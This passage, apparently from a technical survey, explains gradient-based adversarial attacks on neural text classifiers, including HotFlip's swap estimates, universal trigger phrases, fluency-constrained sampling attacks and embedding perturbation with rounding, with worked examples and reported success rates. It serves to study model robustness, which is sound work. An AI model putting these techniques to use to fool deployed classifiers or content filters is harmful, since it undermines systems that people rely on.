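On IMDB the attack flipped 90.64% of the classifier's predictions, but accuracy fell by only 42 points because some of those predictions had been wrong and became right. These figures imply that about 66% of all reviews went from right to wrong and 24% from wrong to right. Since the classifier was right on 74.53% of reviews before the attack, the attack success rate is 66.3 / 74.53, or 89%. The drop in accuracy therefore understates how effective the attack was, although the classifier was weak compared with the LSTM baseline of Miyato and colleagues, which classified more than 92% of IMDB reviews correctly.

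Genre keywords more than doubled the success rate, but they also loosened the constraint on meaning. The average similarity between original and altered reviews, measured with the language-processing library spaCy, fell from 0.97 to 0.92. No readers judged the altered texts. In one printed example, "a real winner" became "a real whiner" and "interesting" disappeared, leaving "made for an 2 hours". The rest of that review is clearly positive, so it probably counts as an adversarial example, though a clumsy one. Samanta and Mehta show the number of changes only as a curve, which is higher with genre keywords throughout, and give no average.

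Their comparison with Liang and colleagues is of little use. They had to guess at heuristics that the earlier paper leaves unclear, and they say their version may not be exact. It flipped the classification of 0.64% of the IMDB reviews. The original method relies on a person to compose plausible sentences, so a program that inserts typos and synonyms is a poor substitute.

Retraining on altered texts raised accuracy on the altered IMDB test reviews from 32.55% to 78.46%. But Samanta and Mehta do not report attacking the retrained network again, and an attacker would presumably adapt to it.

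### From a vector to a number

Most later attacks work on embeddings and so need a rule for turning a word's gradient vector into one score. The common choices are the length of the vector (its Euclidean norm), its largest component in absolute value, which Liang and colleagues used, and its dot product with the word's embedding. Suppose that the review in the invented example also contains "plot" and "truly", with these embeddings and gradients of the positive score:

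| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Norm | Largest component | Gradient · embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 1) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.82 | **0.8** | 1.00 |
| plot | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, −0.6) | **0.85** | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| truly | (2, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.51 | 0.5 | **1.15** |

Each rule puts a different word first, and "plot" is first by one and last by another, because the rules estimate different things. The norm is the most the score can change for a small step of given length in any direction. The largest component is the same quantity for steps along a single coordinate. The dot product estimates how much the score would fall if the word's vector moved to zero, which is one way of deleting the word. None of the rules accounts for which replacements are available. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, makes the similar criticism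 that an attacker using the norm cannot predict what a swap will do, because the norm leaves out the direction.

The norm also has no sign, so it does not separate words that support a label from words that count against it. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, used the squared norm to rank words for a network like Kim's that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. Deleting the top-ranked words reduced accuracy much faster than deleting random ones, so the ranking is informative. But an attacker who replaces a word that counts against the label with a neutral one will strengthen the prediction.

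To compare the rules' accuracy on texts whose important words were known, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial words that determine the label and checked whether each rule ranked them first. On a bidirectional LSTM, the dot product did better than the norm in seven of nine tests and tied in one. With a single planted word in comments labelled for toxicity, the dot product found the word every time, and the norm found it 37% of the time. On BERT, a larger network of a different design, the norm was far better in all nine tests. The best rule therefore depends on the network, and an attacker who copies a rule from work on another architecture may rank the words badly.

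The ranking matters less to an attack than these differences suggest. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared attacks on an LSTM that differed only in the order in which they tried to replace words. Each attack chose replacements by running the classifier on the candidates. Ordering by gradient norm succeeded more often than random order in all six combinations of dataset and candidate set, but usually by two percentage points or less. On Yelp reviews, with synonyms taken from word vectors, the success rates were 49.3% and 47.4%. The gap was largest on short film reviews, at 76.6% against 68.0%. Order has more effect on the number of changes. In the same Yelp test on BERT instead of the LSTM, attacks changed 6.2% of the words on average with the gradient order and 8.2% with the random order.

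Later methods still rank words by gradient. TextBugger, an attack that Wang and colleagues describe in their survey, ranks words by the Jacobian. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) uses the gradient norm for defence, selecting which words to examine when testing whether a text is adversarial.

### Words that max pooling hides

Every gradient-based ranking has a further limit on convolutional classifiers, whichever rule turns a word's gradient vector into a score. Max-over-time pooling passes a gradient only to the window where each filter's output is highest, as the derivative in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) shows.

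Take a single filter that reads two words at a time, with no bias and no non-linear function. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, point out that a window's value is then a sum of separate scores, one for each word in its slot. Suppose the filter responds to unfavourable phrases and adds twice its value to the logit for "negative". The review is "clever plot and solid acting":

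| Window | First slot | Second slot | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| clever plot | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| plot and | 0.6 | 0.5 | **1.1** |
| and solid | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| solid acting | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The window "plot and" has the highest value, so only "plot" and "and" have a nonzero gradient. The gradient is zero for "clever", "solid" and "acting", so any gradient-based ranking puts them last. Suppose an attacker replaces "solid" with "competent", which scores 1.4 in the first slot and −0.1 in the second. The window "competent acting" then has the highest value, 1.4 + 0.3 = 1.7. The filter's output rises by 0.6 and the logit for "negative" by 1.2. If "positive" was ahead by 1.0, replacing this zero-gradient word flips the label.

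This matters only for filters whose output the attacker wants to raise. If the same filter supported the current label, the attacker would want to lower its output, which changing a word outside the winning window can't do. In that case the gradient can instead overestimate the effect of a swap. Replacing "plot" with a word that scores −0.9 in the first slot and 0 in the second lowers the winning window's score by 1.5, from 1.1 to −0.4, as the gradient predicts. But "solid acting" then has the highest score, 0.4, so the filter's output falls by only 0.7. After the swap, "solid" and "acting" have nonzero gradients and the first three words have zero gradients. An attack that ranks the words only once, as Samanta and Mehta's does, misses this change.

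With many filters, few words have a gradient of exactly zero. If the 300 windows that max-pooling selects in Kim's network fell at random in an IMDB review of average length, they would miss fewer than 1% of the words. In practice the windows probably cluster on a few phrases and miss more. Even a non-zero gradient reflects only the filters whose selected windows contain the word, so it doesn't show how a substitution would affect the other filters.

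Many windows also win with a low score simply because nothing else in the text scored higher, as "plot and" does above. Jacovi and colleagues call these wins accidental, and in a film-review classifier they could discard about 44% of the pooled values without losing accuracy. An attacker who follows the gradient of an accidental winner ends up at words with no real bearing on the label.

Inserting phrases avoids part of the problem. The hot training phrases of Liang and colleagues had large gradients in the texts they came from, so an attacker can insert them to create new winners without any gradient at the insertion point. In a classifier of electronics reviews, Jacovi and colleagues found that the filters' highest-scoring phrases in real text scored about 30% less than the best possible combinations of words. They suggested that a few odd phrases could therefore push filters beyond their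 usual range and cause errors, but did not test this.

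## December 2017 to 2019: Estimating the effect of a swap from one backward pass

Earlier attacks in 2017 used the gradient to choose which position to change and took the replacement from another source. In December of that year, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used it in *HotFlip* to choose both. Their method estimates how much every possible swap at every position would raise the classifier's loss, using one forward and one backward pass. They designed it for character-level classifiers and then adapted it to words. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla text classifiers, still lists it first among white-box attacks.

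### A swap as a direction

The word at position i can be represented as a one-hot vector xᵢ, with a 1 in the entry for that word and a 0 in the entry for every other vocabulary word. If E is the embedding matrix, with one column per word, then the product E xᵢ is the word's embedding. The loss J is therefore a function of the one-hot vectors, and an attacker can differentiate it with respect to them, even though a real text never contains a mixture such as 0.9 of one word and 0.1 of another.

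Replacing word a with word b at position i adds a vector v to xᵢ, with −1 in the entry for a, +1 in the entry for b and 0 elsewhere. The directional derivative along v is a first-order approximation of the change in the loss. Only two entries of v are non-zero, so it reduces to a difference:

change in J ≈ ∇J · v = ∂J/∂xᵢ[b] − ∂J/∂xᵢ[a]

For a word-level classifier, the chain rule gives each of these entries as a dot product. If gᵢ is the input gradient at position i and eₖ the embedding of word k, then ∂J/∂xᵢ[k] = gᵢ · eₖ, and so

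change in J ≈ gᵢ · (e_b − e_a)

Ebrahimi and colleagues leave the linear estimate in its one-hot form, while *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) writes it in terms of embeddings for attacks on translation systems. The attack picks the combination of position and word with the largest estimate.

The same arithmetic works for a class score, which the attacker wants to lower. In the invented example the gradient at "good" is (0.8, 0.2), and the four words come out as follows:

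| Word | Embedding | Gradient · embedding | Linear estimate of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0 |
| fine | (0.8, 0.9) | 0.82 | −0.18 |
| decent | (0.4, 1.3) | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| awful | (−1.5, −0.5) | −1.30 | −2.30 |

An attacker who searches the whole vocabulary will still choose "awful", while one limited to the synonyms "fine" and "decent" will choose "decent". Both choices rely on an estimate that assumes the slope at "good" stays constant all the way to the new word, so the classifier's actual response can differ.

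### Several swaps and their cost

One swap is often not enough, and the best second swap depends on the first. Ebrahimi and colleagues search for combinations with a beam search, which keeps the b most promising altered texts at each stage:

1. Run the classifier forwards and backwards on the original text, and estimate the effect of every single swap.
2. Keep the b altered texts with the highest estimates.
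3. Run the classifier forwards and backwards on each of them. Add the estimate for each possible next swap to the total that the text has already collected.
4. Keep the b texts with the highest totals, and repeat up to a limit of r swaps.

The score of three successive changes is ∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃, where x₀ is the original text and x₁ and x₂ are the texts after one and two changes. Each derivative is taken at the current text, which avoids the outdated gradients in the pseudo-code of Papernot and colleagues.

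A beam search of width b that makes r swaps needs about br forward passes and as many backward passes. Evaluating every possible change exactly at every stage would take about brL|V| forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| the size of the vocabulary. For a 71-word review, a 10,000-word vocabulary, a beam of 10 and two swaps, the search takes 20 passes in each direction, while exact evaluation would take 14.2 million forward passes. The saving grows with the vocabulary, so it is much larger for words than for characters.

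Estimating the effects of all 710,000 single swaps in that review still takes one matrix product of about 91 million multiplications, if the embeddings have 128 coordinates. An LSTM with 128 hidden units needs roughly 9 million multiplications to read the review once, so the estimates take about as much computation as ten forward passes. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* reports that the product takes no more computation than the logits in the forward pass, but it studies translation models, which already score tens of thousands of words for every word they produce.

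The method also starts from scratch on every text. *White-to-Black* (2019) calls this one of the method's main drawbacks and uses the output of the character-level attack to train a second network that produces similar changes without access to the target's gradients.

A follow-up paper, *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018), improved the beam search by ranking each text by its true loss so far plus the estimated effect of the next change. The original search added up estimates instead. The new ranking worked better, and the true loss requires no extra computation because the forward pass has already produced it.

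The same paper tested the accuracy of these estimates. For every word of each German test sentence, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou made the character change with the highest estimate, then compared the sum of the estimates with the true rise in the loss. The rank correlation was 0.61, and the estimates varied less than the true values. They consider this good enough for ranking changes. However, both quantities are sums over the words of a sentence and tend to be larger for longer sentences, which may account for part of the correlation. The experiment did not measure whether the estimates correctly rank the candidates for one position, which an attacker needs when choosing between "fine" and "decent".

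### The test on words

The beam search made a character-level news classifier misclassify more than 90% of articles with at least 90% confidence. To reach 50% confidence, it changed an average of only 4.18% of the characters. People's median accuracy in labelling the articles fell only from 87.49% on the originals to 85.71% on the altered versions.

For words, Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked Kim's convolutional network. They trained it on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews with labels for sentiment. To keep the correct label from changing, they allowed a swap only under these conditions:

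- The cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings is above 0.8. (The cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.)
- The two words have the same part of speech.
- The old word is not a stop-word, meaning a common grammatical word such as "the", and the new word is not another form of the old one.

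In the invented example, "fine" (0.998) and "decent" (0.88) meet the first condition, and "awful" (−0.89) does not. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and few pairs of words are likely to be that close.

The attack found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences that the network had classified correctly, with one or two swaps in each. In two of the five that the paper prints, replacing a word of praise with a stronger one changes the network's prediction from negative to positive. One of these sentences calls "Enigma" a good name for an obtuse and unapproachable film, and the prediction changes when "good" becomes "terrific". The praise applies only to the title, but the network apparently gave the word its usual weight.

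Ebrahimi and colleagues say the word-level model was much more robust because a new word often changes the meaning, so the attack has to rule out most of the vocabulary. A character attack needs few restrictions because readers can still understand a misspelled word.

Their other reason is that a character-level model computes a vector for any string, not only for the words in a table. Its embedding space is therefore much more densely filled, and changing one letter can move a word a long way. After "local" became "loral", for instance, its nearest neighbours were words like "moral" and "coral". The evidence is a handful of words that they picked because the original word was no longer among the changed word's five nearest neighbours, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

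The 2% success rate also reflects the conditions on swaps more than it reflects the network. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't report a success rate without those conditions, or one for computing the exact effect of every permitted swap, which would have been feasible with so few candidates. Under looser rules, Samanta and Mehta had reached 40% on another convolutional classifier of film reviews.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used the linear estimate on the same Treebank without a similarity constraint. They looked for three words that, when placed in front of any positive sentence, would make a bidirectional LSTM label it negative. The search starts with "the" repeated, averages the gradient over a batch of sentences, and ranks the entire vocabulary by the linear estimate at each of the three positions. It then runs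 the classifier on the best few candidates. They used a block list to exclude words that express sentiment themselves.

The search produced "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut the accuracy on positive sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%. Adding a single word cut it to 46%, and adding ten cut it to 13%. The original sentence is left unchanged, so a reader would still call it positive, but would notice the nonsense at the front. The network is also a different type from Kim's. Even so, it seems that word-level classifiers are quite easy to mislead once the attacker no longer needs a near-synonym. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, have since made such phrases more natural by filtering on parts of speech and penalizing improbable wording, and still cut accuracy on the Treebank to as low as 4% for positive sentences and 12% for negative ones.

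Later versions of the word-level attack differ in ways that affect its results. TextAttack, a Python library of attacks on language models, caps the number of changed words at two, based on the remark that the 41 examples needed one or two swaps. It takes its beam width of 10 from the character experiment. AllenNLP, another library, first picks the word with the largest gradient norm and then looks for the best replacement.

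That shortcut can miss the best swap. In the invented review, "plot" has a slightly larger gradient norm than "good", so the shortcut picks "plot". Among the words listed so far, the best replacement for "plot" has an estimate of −0.6. The original method compares swaps at all positions and would find the one at "good", with an estimate of −2.3.

*OutFlip* (2021), which alters sentences to train systems to recognise unfamiliar requests, keeps the joint choice and includes the similarity threshold and the part-of-speech test in the maximisation. *Less is More* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the similarity threshold with a list of synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, which are word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The paper tests this version and five black-box attacks on convolutional, LSTM and BERT classifiers. In 91% of the altered texts, the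 words were on average rarer in the training data than those in the originals. This figure pools all six attacks, so the share due to the gradient attack is unknown.

### Adding a language model

HotFlip's conditions compare the new word with the old one and take no account of the words around it, so a swap can satisfy all of them and still read badly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, describe an attack from 2019 that brings in a language model, a program that estimates how probable a piece of text is. They treat the attack as a sampling problem. A text x should come up in proportion to

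π(x) = LM(x) · C(ỹ | x)

where LM(x) is the probability of the text under the language model and C(ỹ | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label ỹ. Texts that are both fluent and misclassified get high values. To draw from this distribution they use Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a general method from the 1950s that makes random changes and accepts or rejects each one:

1. Move to the next word of the text, starting again from the beginning after the last one.
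2. Preselect 30 candidates for that position.
3. Run the classifier on the text with each candidate in place, and draw one with a probability proportional to π.
4. Accept the new text x′ with probability min{1, π(x′) g(x | x′) / (π(x) g(x′ | x))}, where g(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. Otherwise keep the old text.
5. Stop when the label changes, or after 200 proposals.

Because acceptance is random, the sampler can take a step that lowers π and so leave a text that no single swap improves, where a beam search that keeps only the best texts can get stuck.

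The version without gradients preselects by language model alone. It multiplies the probability of a word given everything before it by its probability given everything after it. The gradient version multiplies this product by a cosine:

score(w) = LM(w | before) · LM(w | after) · cos(∂L̃/∂e_m, e_m − e)

Here e_m is the embedding of the current word, e is the embedding of the candidate, and L̃ is the loss with respect to the wrong label. The attacker wants L̃ to fall, so the step from e_m to e should run against the gradient, which is why the formula subtracts e from e_m. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, whereas a language model's probabilities for different words can differ by factors of thousands. The cosine therefore probably acts mostly as a filter, removing words in the wrong direction but doing little to reorder the others.

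Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 IMDB reviews that the target model, a bidirectional LSTM with 83.1% test accuracy, had classified correctly. The attack was not allowed to change sentiment words or negations. They compared both versions with a genetic attack, which evolves a population of altered texts without using gradients. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model (here GPT-2), and lower is better.

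| | Attack success rate | Classifier runs per review | Perplexity | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 98.7% | 1,427.5 | 421.1 | not applicable |
| Sampling without gradients | 98.7% | 1,372.1 | 385.6 | 17.9% |
| Sampling with gradients | 99.9% | 748.2 | 375.3 | 34.4% |

The two versions had similar success rates, but the gradient version needed 45% fewer runs. The gradient may not account for all of that reduction, because the version without it also inserts and deletes words, while the gradient version only replaces them. The paper does not separate the effects of these two differences. The gradient version leaves out insertion because adding a word is a jump for which the authors could not find a usable derivative. HotFlip handles the insertion of a character as a series of flips that move each later character in the word along one place.

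Three volunteers labelled 40 of the altered reviews from each attack. They agreed with the original label for 96.7% of those made with gradients and 99.2% of those made without, a difference of three judgments out of 120. They also ranked the texts for 20 examples from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, for fluency from 1 (best) to 3. The gradient version ranked worst, averaging 2.03 against 1.80 for sampling without gradients and 1.93 for the genetic attack, although its perplexity was the lowest. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gradient favours less natural words. With so few examples that is a guess, but it fits the general pattern that attacks that push harder against the classifier produce less fluent text.

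The language model keeps sentences grammatical but does nothing to preserve their meaning. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth and the second describes a male with a device near his mouth, so the second follows from the first. The attack changed the ending to "near his home", and the classifier then predicted that the second sentence no longer followed. That prediction is correct, so the altered pair is not an adversarial example. The volunteers checked the labels only for the film reviews. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) adds that the method cannot limit the share of words it changes.

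### Sign, dot product and cosine

By 2019 attackers therefore had three ways of turning the same gradient into a choice of word. Papernot and colleagues counted the coordinates whose signs disagree, Ebrahimi and colleagues took the dot product, and Zhang and colleagues took the cosine. In the invented example, with the attacker trying to lower the score, they give:

| Candidate for "good" | Sign disagreements | Linear estimate | Cosine |
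|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0 | −0.18 | 0.98 |
| decent | 1 | −0.42 | 0.76 |
| awful | 0 | −2.30 | 0.96 |

If the two synonyms are the only candidates, the sign rule and the cosine select "fine" and the dot product selects "decent". If "awful" is also a candidate, it ranks first by the dot product, ties for first by the sign rule, and ranks a close second by the cosine.

The numbers differ because the cosine is the dot product divided by the length of the gradient and the length of the step. It therefore measures the predicted effect per unit of distance rather than the whole predicted effect. A word 0.01 away from "good" in exactly the right direction would have a cosine of 1 but would lower the score by only about 0.008, too little to help an attacker. The dot product is instead biased towards distant words, for which the straight-line estimate is least reliable and the meaning is most likely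 to have changed. The sign rule, like the cosine, ignores the length of the step.

These rules can be combined. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* keeps the dot product but replaces the gradient with its signs. It reports that this improved the attacks, but gives no figures. It also limits the bias towards distant words by allowing only the ten nearest neighbours of the original word. On LSTM translation models, this restriction reduced the damage to the translations by about 40%, but made the altered sentences only somewhat more similar to the originals, raising their character overlap from between 70 and 74 to about 78 on a 100-point scale. The nearest neighbours were not always synonyms. In a French sentence meaning "Why do this?", the unrestricted attack replaced "why" with a word for "building", and the restricted one replaced it with a word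 for "interrogate".

*Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (Cheng, Jiang and Macherey, 2019) gives the gradient more influence than Zhang and colleagues' formula does. A language model proposes the ten most probable words for a position, and the method chooses among them by the cosine alone.

Dividing by the length of the gradient also makes cosines at different positions incomparable, because a word with a tiny gradient can still have a candidate with a cosine near 1. An attack that relies on cosines therefore needs a separate way to choose which word to replace. Cheng and colleagues choose positions at random, and Zhang and colleagues go through the text word by word. The dot product estimates the change in the loss itself, in the same units at every position, so HotFlip can choose the position and the replacement in a single step.

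## 2018 to 2019: Perturbing embeddings and rounding to the nearest word

The attacks described so far choose among the vectors of real words. In *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* (January 2018), Gong, Wang and colleagues instead shifted the embeddings freely, as an attack on images shifts pixels, and then replaced each shifted vector with the nearest word vector. This last step is usually called rounding or projection.

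With this approach, any attack from image research can be used on text without writing rules or lists of synonyms. But rounding undoes most small perturbations and turns many large ones into odd words.

### Three kinds of noise

Gong and colleagues used GloVe, a public table of 300-dimensional vectors for about 2.2 million words. They looked up the vector of every word in the text, perturbed all the vectors together, and rounded each one to the nearest GloVe vector. An exact search through 2.2 million vectors for every word is slow, so they used an approximate search.

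They tried three perturbations. Sign noise uses the fast gradient sign method, which moves every coordinate by ε. Gradient noise is ε times the gradient. The third is DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed to find the smallest change that alters an image's label.

DeepFool starts from the case of a linear classifier f(x) = w · x + b, whose label is the sign of f. The boundary between the two labels is the plane where f = 0, and the shortest way to reach it is perpendicular to it:

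r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

A neural network is not linear, so DeepFool treats it as linear around the current point, with the gradient ∇f(x) in the place of w. It takes the step, computes a new gradient and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it works out the distance to the boundary with each rival class k,

|f_k(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖

where c is the original class, and steps towards the closest boundary. The steps tend to end on the boundary rather than beyond it, so the method finally multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02. The search is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, but it comes much closer than the sign method. On GoogLeNet its average perturbation had 0.19% of the length of the image vector, against 4.7% for sign noise.

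Suppose the attacker in the invented example wants to lower the linear estimate of the score by 0.08. DeepFool's formula gives the step −0.08 · (0.8, 0.2) / 0.68 = (−0.094, −0.024), which has length 0.097. The sign-noise step for the same decrease is (−0.08, −0.08), which has length 0.113.

Attackers want small perturbations to images, but in text, rounding to the nearest word tends to erase them. Gong and colleagues therefore multiplied DeepFool's perturbation by 20 to 50 instead of 1.02.

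### Accuracy before and after rounding

The target was a convolutional classifier with max pooling. Gong and colleagues trained it on IMDB film reviews, on Reuters newswires about either company acquisitions or earnings (Reuters-2), and on newswires from five other topics (Reuters-5). They measured its accuracy twice, on the perturbed embeddings and again on the text after rounding. Only the second figure describes an attack that someone could carry out by submitting a text. These are the results for sign noise, in per cent:

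| Step ε | IMDB, embeddings | IMDB, text | Reuters-2, embeddings | Reuters-2, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 87.9 | 87.9 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| 0.25 | 12.1 | 67.7 | 1.5 | 96.8 |
| 0.30 | 12.1 | 40.7 | 1.5 | 91.1 |
| 0.35 | 12.1 | 19.9 | 1.5 | 79.3 |
| 0.40 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 65.0 |

Accuracy on the perturbed embeddings does not depend on the step size, and on both datasets it is exactly 100% minus the clean accuracy. The noise must have flipped every prediction, right or wrong. The attack must have raised the loss on the label the classifier predicted, because raising the loss on the correct label would have left the wrong predictions wrong and reduced accuracy to zero.

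The attack never failed on embeddings, but after the perturbed embeddings were rounded to the nearest words, a step of 0.25 lowered the classifier's accuracy on Reuters-2 by less than two percentage points. A Reuters-2 newswire has up to 160 words, or 48,000 embedding coordinates, and small shifts in all of them add up. Rounding returns most words to the originals, which removes their contributions.

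Gradient noise did worse, lowering accuracy on IMDB text only to 79.6% even with a multiplier of 100. Gong and colleagues explain that most of the gradients are close to zero, as one expects from a confident classifier. DeepFool lowered accuracy on IMDB text to 83.0% with a multiplier of 20 and to 64.2% with 50. On Reuters-5, it lowered accuracy much further, from 87.0% on clean text to 14.0% with a multiplier of 50.

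DeepFool runs until the label changes, yet accuracy on the IMDB embeddings was still about 55%. Gong and colleagues do not explain this. The reason may be that they gave the two-class networks an output that saturates near −1 and 1, because the gradients of a saturated output are a poor guide to the distance from the boundary.

*Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* was withdrawn two days after it was posted, with a comment that it "lacks some crucial details" and that a full version would be resubmitted. Its figures are provisional, but the gap between the figures for embeddings and for text is much too wide to be an accident, and it has a geometric explanation.

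### When a word changes

Let x be a word's embedding, d the noise added to it and z the embedding of another word. Rounding prefers z to x if x + d is closer to z, that is, if

‖x + d − z‖² < ‖d‖²

Expanding the left side gives ‖d‖² − 2 d · (z − x) + ‖z − x‖². The two terms ‖d‖² cancel, which leaves

d · (z − x) > ½ ‖z − x‖²

The component of the noise d in the direction from x to z must be longer than half the distance between them. Equivalently, the cosine of the angle between d and z − x must exceed ‖z − x‖ / (2‖d‖).

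Sign noise of 0.25 per coordinate in 300 dimensions has length 0.25 × √300 = 4.33. To round to a neighbour at distance 5, the embedding must move more than 2.5 towards it, so the cosine between the noise and the direction to the neighbour must be above 2.5 / 4.33 = 0.58. Two unrelated directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√300, or 0.06. So an embedding can move nearly as far as the distance to the neighbour and still round back to the original word.

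A large vocabulary makes it only slightly easier for noise to reach another word. If the directions to other words were random, the best-aligned of 2.2 million would have a cosine of about 0.3 with the noise. Noise of 0.25 could then reach only words within 2.6 of the original, and noise of 0.40 only those within 4.2. Real embeddings cluster, so some words exceed these limits, but the calculation shows why a modest change in ε changes the rounded text so much.

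A distance of 5 is realistic for these vectors. Gong and colleagues report the Word Mover's Distance between each altered text they print and its original, which is the smallest average distance that words must move in embedding space to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the share of words changed gives the rough distance between a word and its replacement, which is 4.3, 4.8 and 5.8 for the three examples made with sign noise.

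The condition also determines which words change. Sign noise has the same length for every word except those hidden by max pooling, which receive none. A word therefore changes if it has close neighbours in about the right direction, whether or not the prediction depends on it. In the examples, "June" became "July", "31" became "29" and "or" became "and/or". DeepFool and gradient noise are larger for words with large derivatives, so when the noise is scaled up heavily, a few important words cross the threshold first. This fits Gong and colleagues' observation that DeepFool often changed the label by replacing only one word.

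In two dimensions it is much easier to hit a word. Take sign noise that lowers the score of the invented review, and suppose the vocabulary has only the six words that have appeared so far. "Good" then goes through these stages:

| Step ε | Perturbed vector | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (0.95, 0.95) | good |
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.9) | fine |
| 0.4 | (0.6, 0.6) | plot |
| 1.5 | (−0.5, −0.5) | awful |

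The nearest word changes to "fine" once ε passes 0.083, because 0.3ε then exceeds half of 0.05. Only steps between 0.083 and about 0.32 produce an acceptable swap. "Decent" is never the nearest word, because "fine" is closer to every point on the path. DeepFool's step of length 0.097 rounds back to "good", with or without the extra 2%. The same step multiplied by 20 lands nearest to "awful".

### Unrelated words and opposites

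Rounding most often fails by returning the original word, but when a word does change, the new one may be unrelated to it. DeepFool changed a complaint that a book "was sooooooo cliché" to "was sooooooo TahitiNut", and a newswire about "68 MLN STG" (68 million pounds sterling) to "68 ARL STG". The embedding table's 2.2 million entries include many names, misspellings and fragments, and a vector pushed far from its own word may be closest to one of those.

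The substituted word may also be a near neighbour that means the opposite. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) list "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the GloVe neighbours of "expensive", and "west" as the first neighbour of "east". Under the rounding condition, such close words are the easiest to reach. A smaller step does not help, because it rules out more distant synonyms before it rules out a close antonym.

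In one of Gong and colleagues' sign-noise examples, the attack changes a film review's phrase "still gives you an eerie feeling" to "not gives you considered unnerving feeling". "Unnerving" is a good substitute for "eerie", but "considered" is unrelated to "an", and replacing "still" with "not" reverses the meaning.

Word Mover's Distance, which they proposed as a measure of quality, does not catch such reversals. Gradient noise changed the rating at the end of one film review from "4/10" to "7/10". The distance for that text is 0.0089, the lowest of all the examples they print, even though the reviewer's verdict changed. The "TahitiNut" example has a distance of 0.0317. Like rounding, the measure relies on distances between word vectors, so replacing a word with its opposite counts as a small change when their vectors are close.

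No step size solves all these problems at once, because larger steps change more words but also bring in more unrelated ones. When Xu, Zhong and colleagues reran the attacks on recurrent and convolutional classifiers in *Elephant in the Room* (2020), they got mostly incoherent text. A word stays the same if the noise added to it is too small, so the same group overstated the problem in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) when they criticised the method for replacing every word with its nearest neighbour. In the texts that Gong and colleagues print, between 0.3% and 20% of the words are changed. Still, Xu, Zhong and colleagues recommend replacing words one at a time and stopping as soon as the label changes, which would avoid many unnecessary swaps.

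### Perturbing only towards existing words

A few months later, *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) restricted the perturbation itself. It extended the adversarial training of Miyato and colleagues, whose perturbed embeddings do not correspond to any text, and aimed to make the adversary's changes readable.

For each word x in the text, they take the ten nearest words z₁ to z₁₀ and the unit vectors that point from x to each of them, u_k = (z_k − x) / ‖z_k − x‖. The perturbation must be a weighted sum of these directions:

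r = α₁u₁ + … + α₁₀u₁₀

The weights are the gradient of the loss with respect to α, scaled so that the vector of all the weights in the text has length ε. By the chain rule, the gradient for weight k is g · u_k, where g is the input gradient. This equals the linear estimate of the change in loss from swapping in word k, divided by the distance to that word, so it ranks the neighbours in the same order as the cosine.

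In the invented example, "good" has only two neighbours, "fine" and "decent", and their weights are in the ratio 0.81 to 0.63. The perturbation therefore points between the two words, not directly at either. To read it as text, Sato and colleagues pick the neighbour with the largest weight, here "fine".

They tested the method as a regulariser for an LSTM they had pre-trained as a language model. The table gives error rates in per cent. "Free" is the earlier method, which allows perturbations in any direction, and "restricted" is theirs. The virtual versions need no labels.

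| Dataset | Baseline | Adversarial, free | Adversarial, restricted | Virtual, free | Virtual, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.05 | 6.12 | 6.08 | 5.69 | 5.66 |
| Elec | 6.24 | 5.94 | 5.58 | 5.66 | 5.18 |
| RCV1 | 12.01 | 10.93 | 10.07 | 11.80 | 11.68 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.36 | 15.84 | 14.24 | 14.26 | 14.12 |
| DBpedia | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

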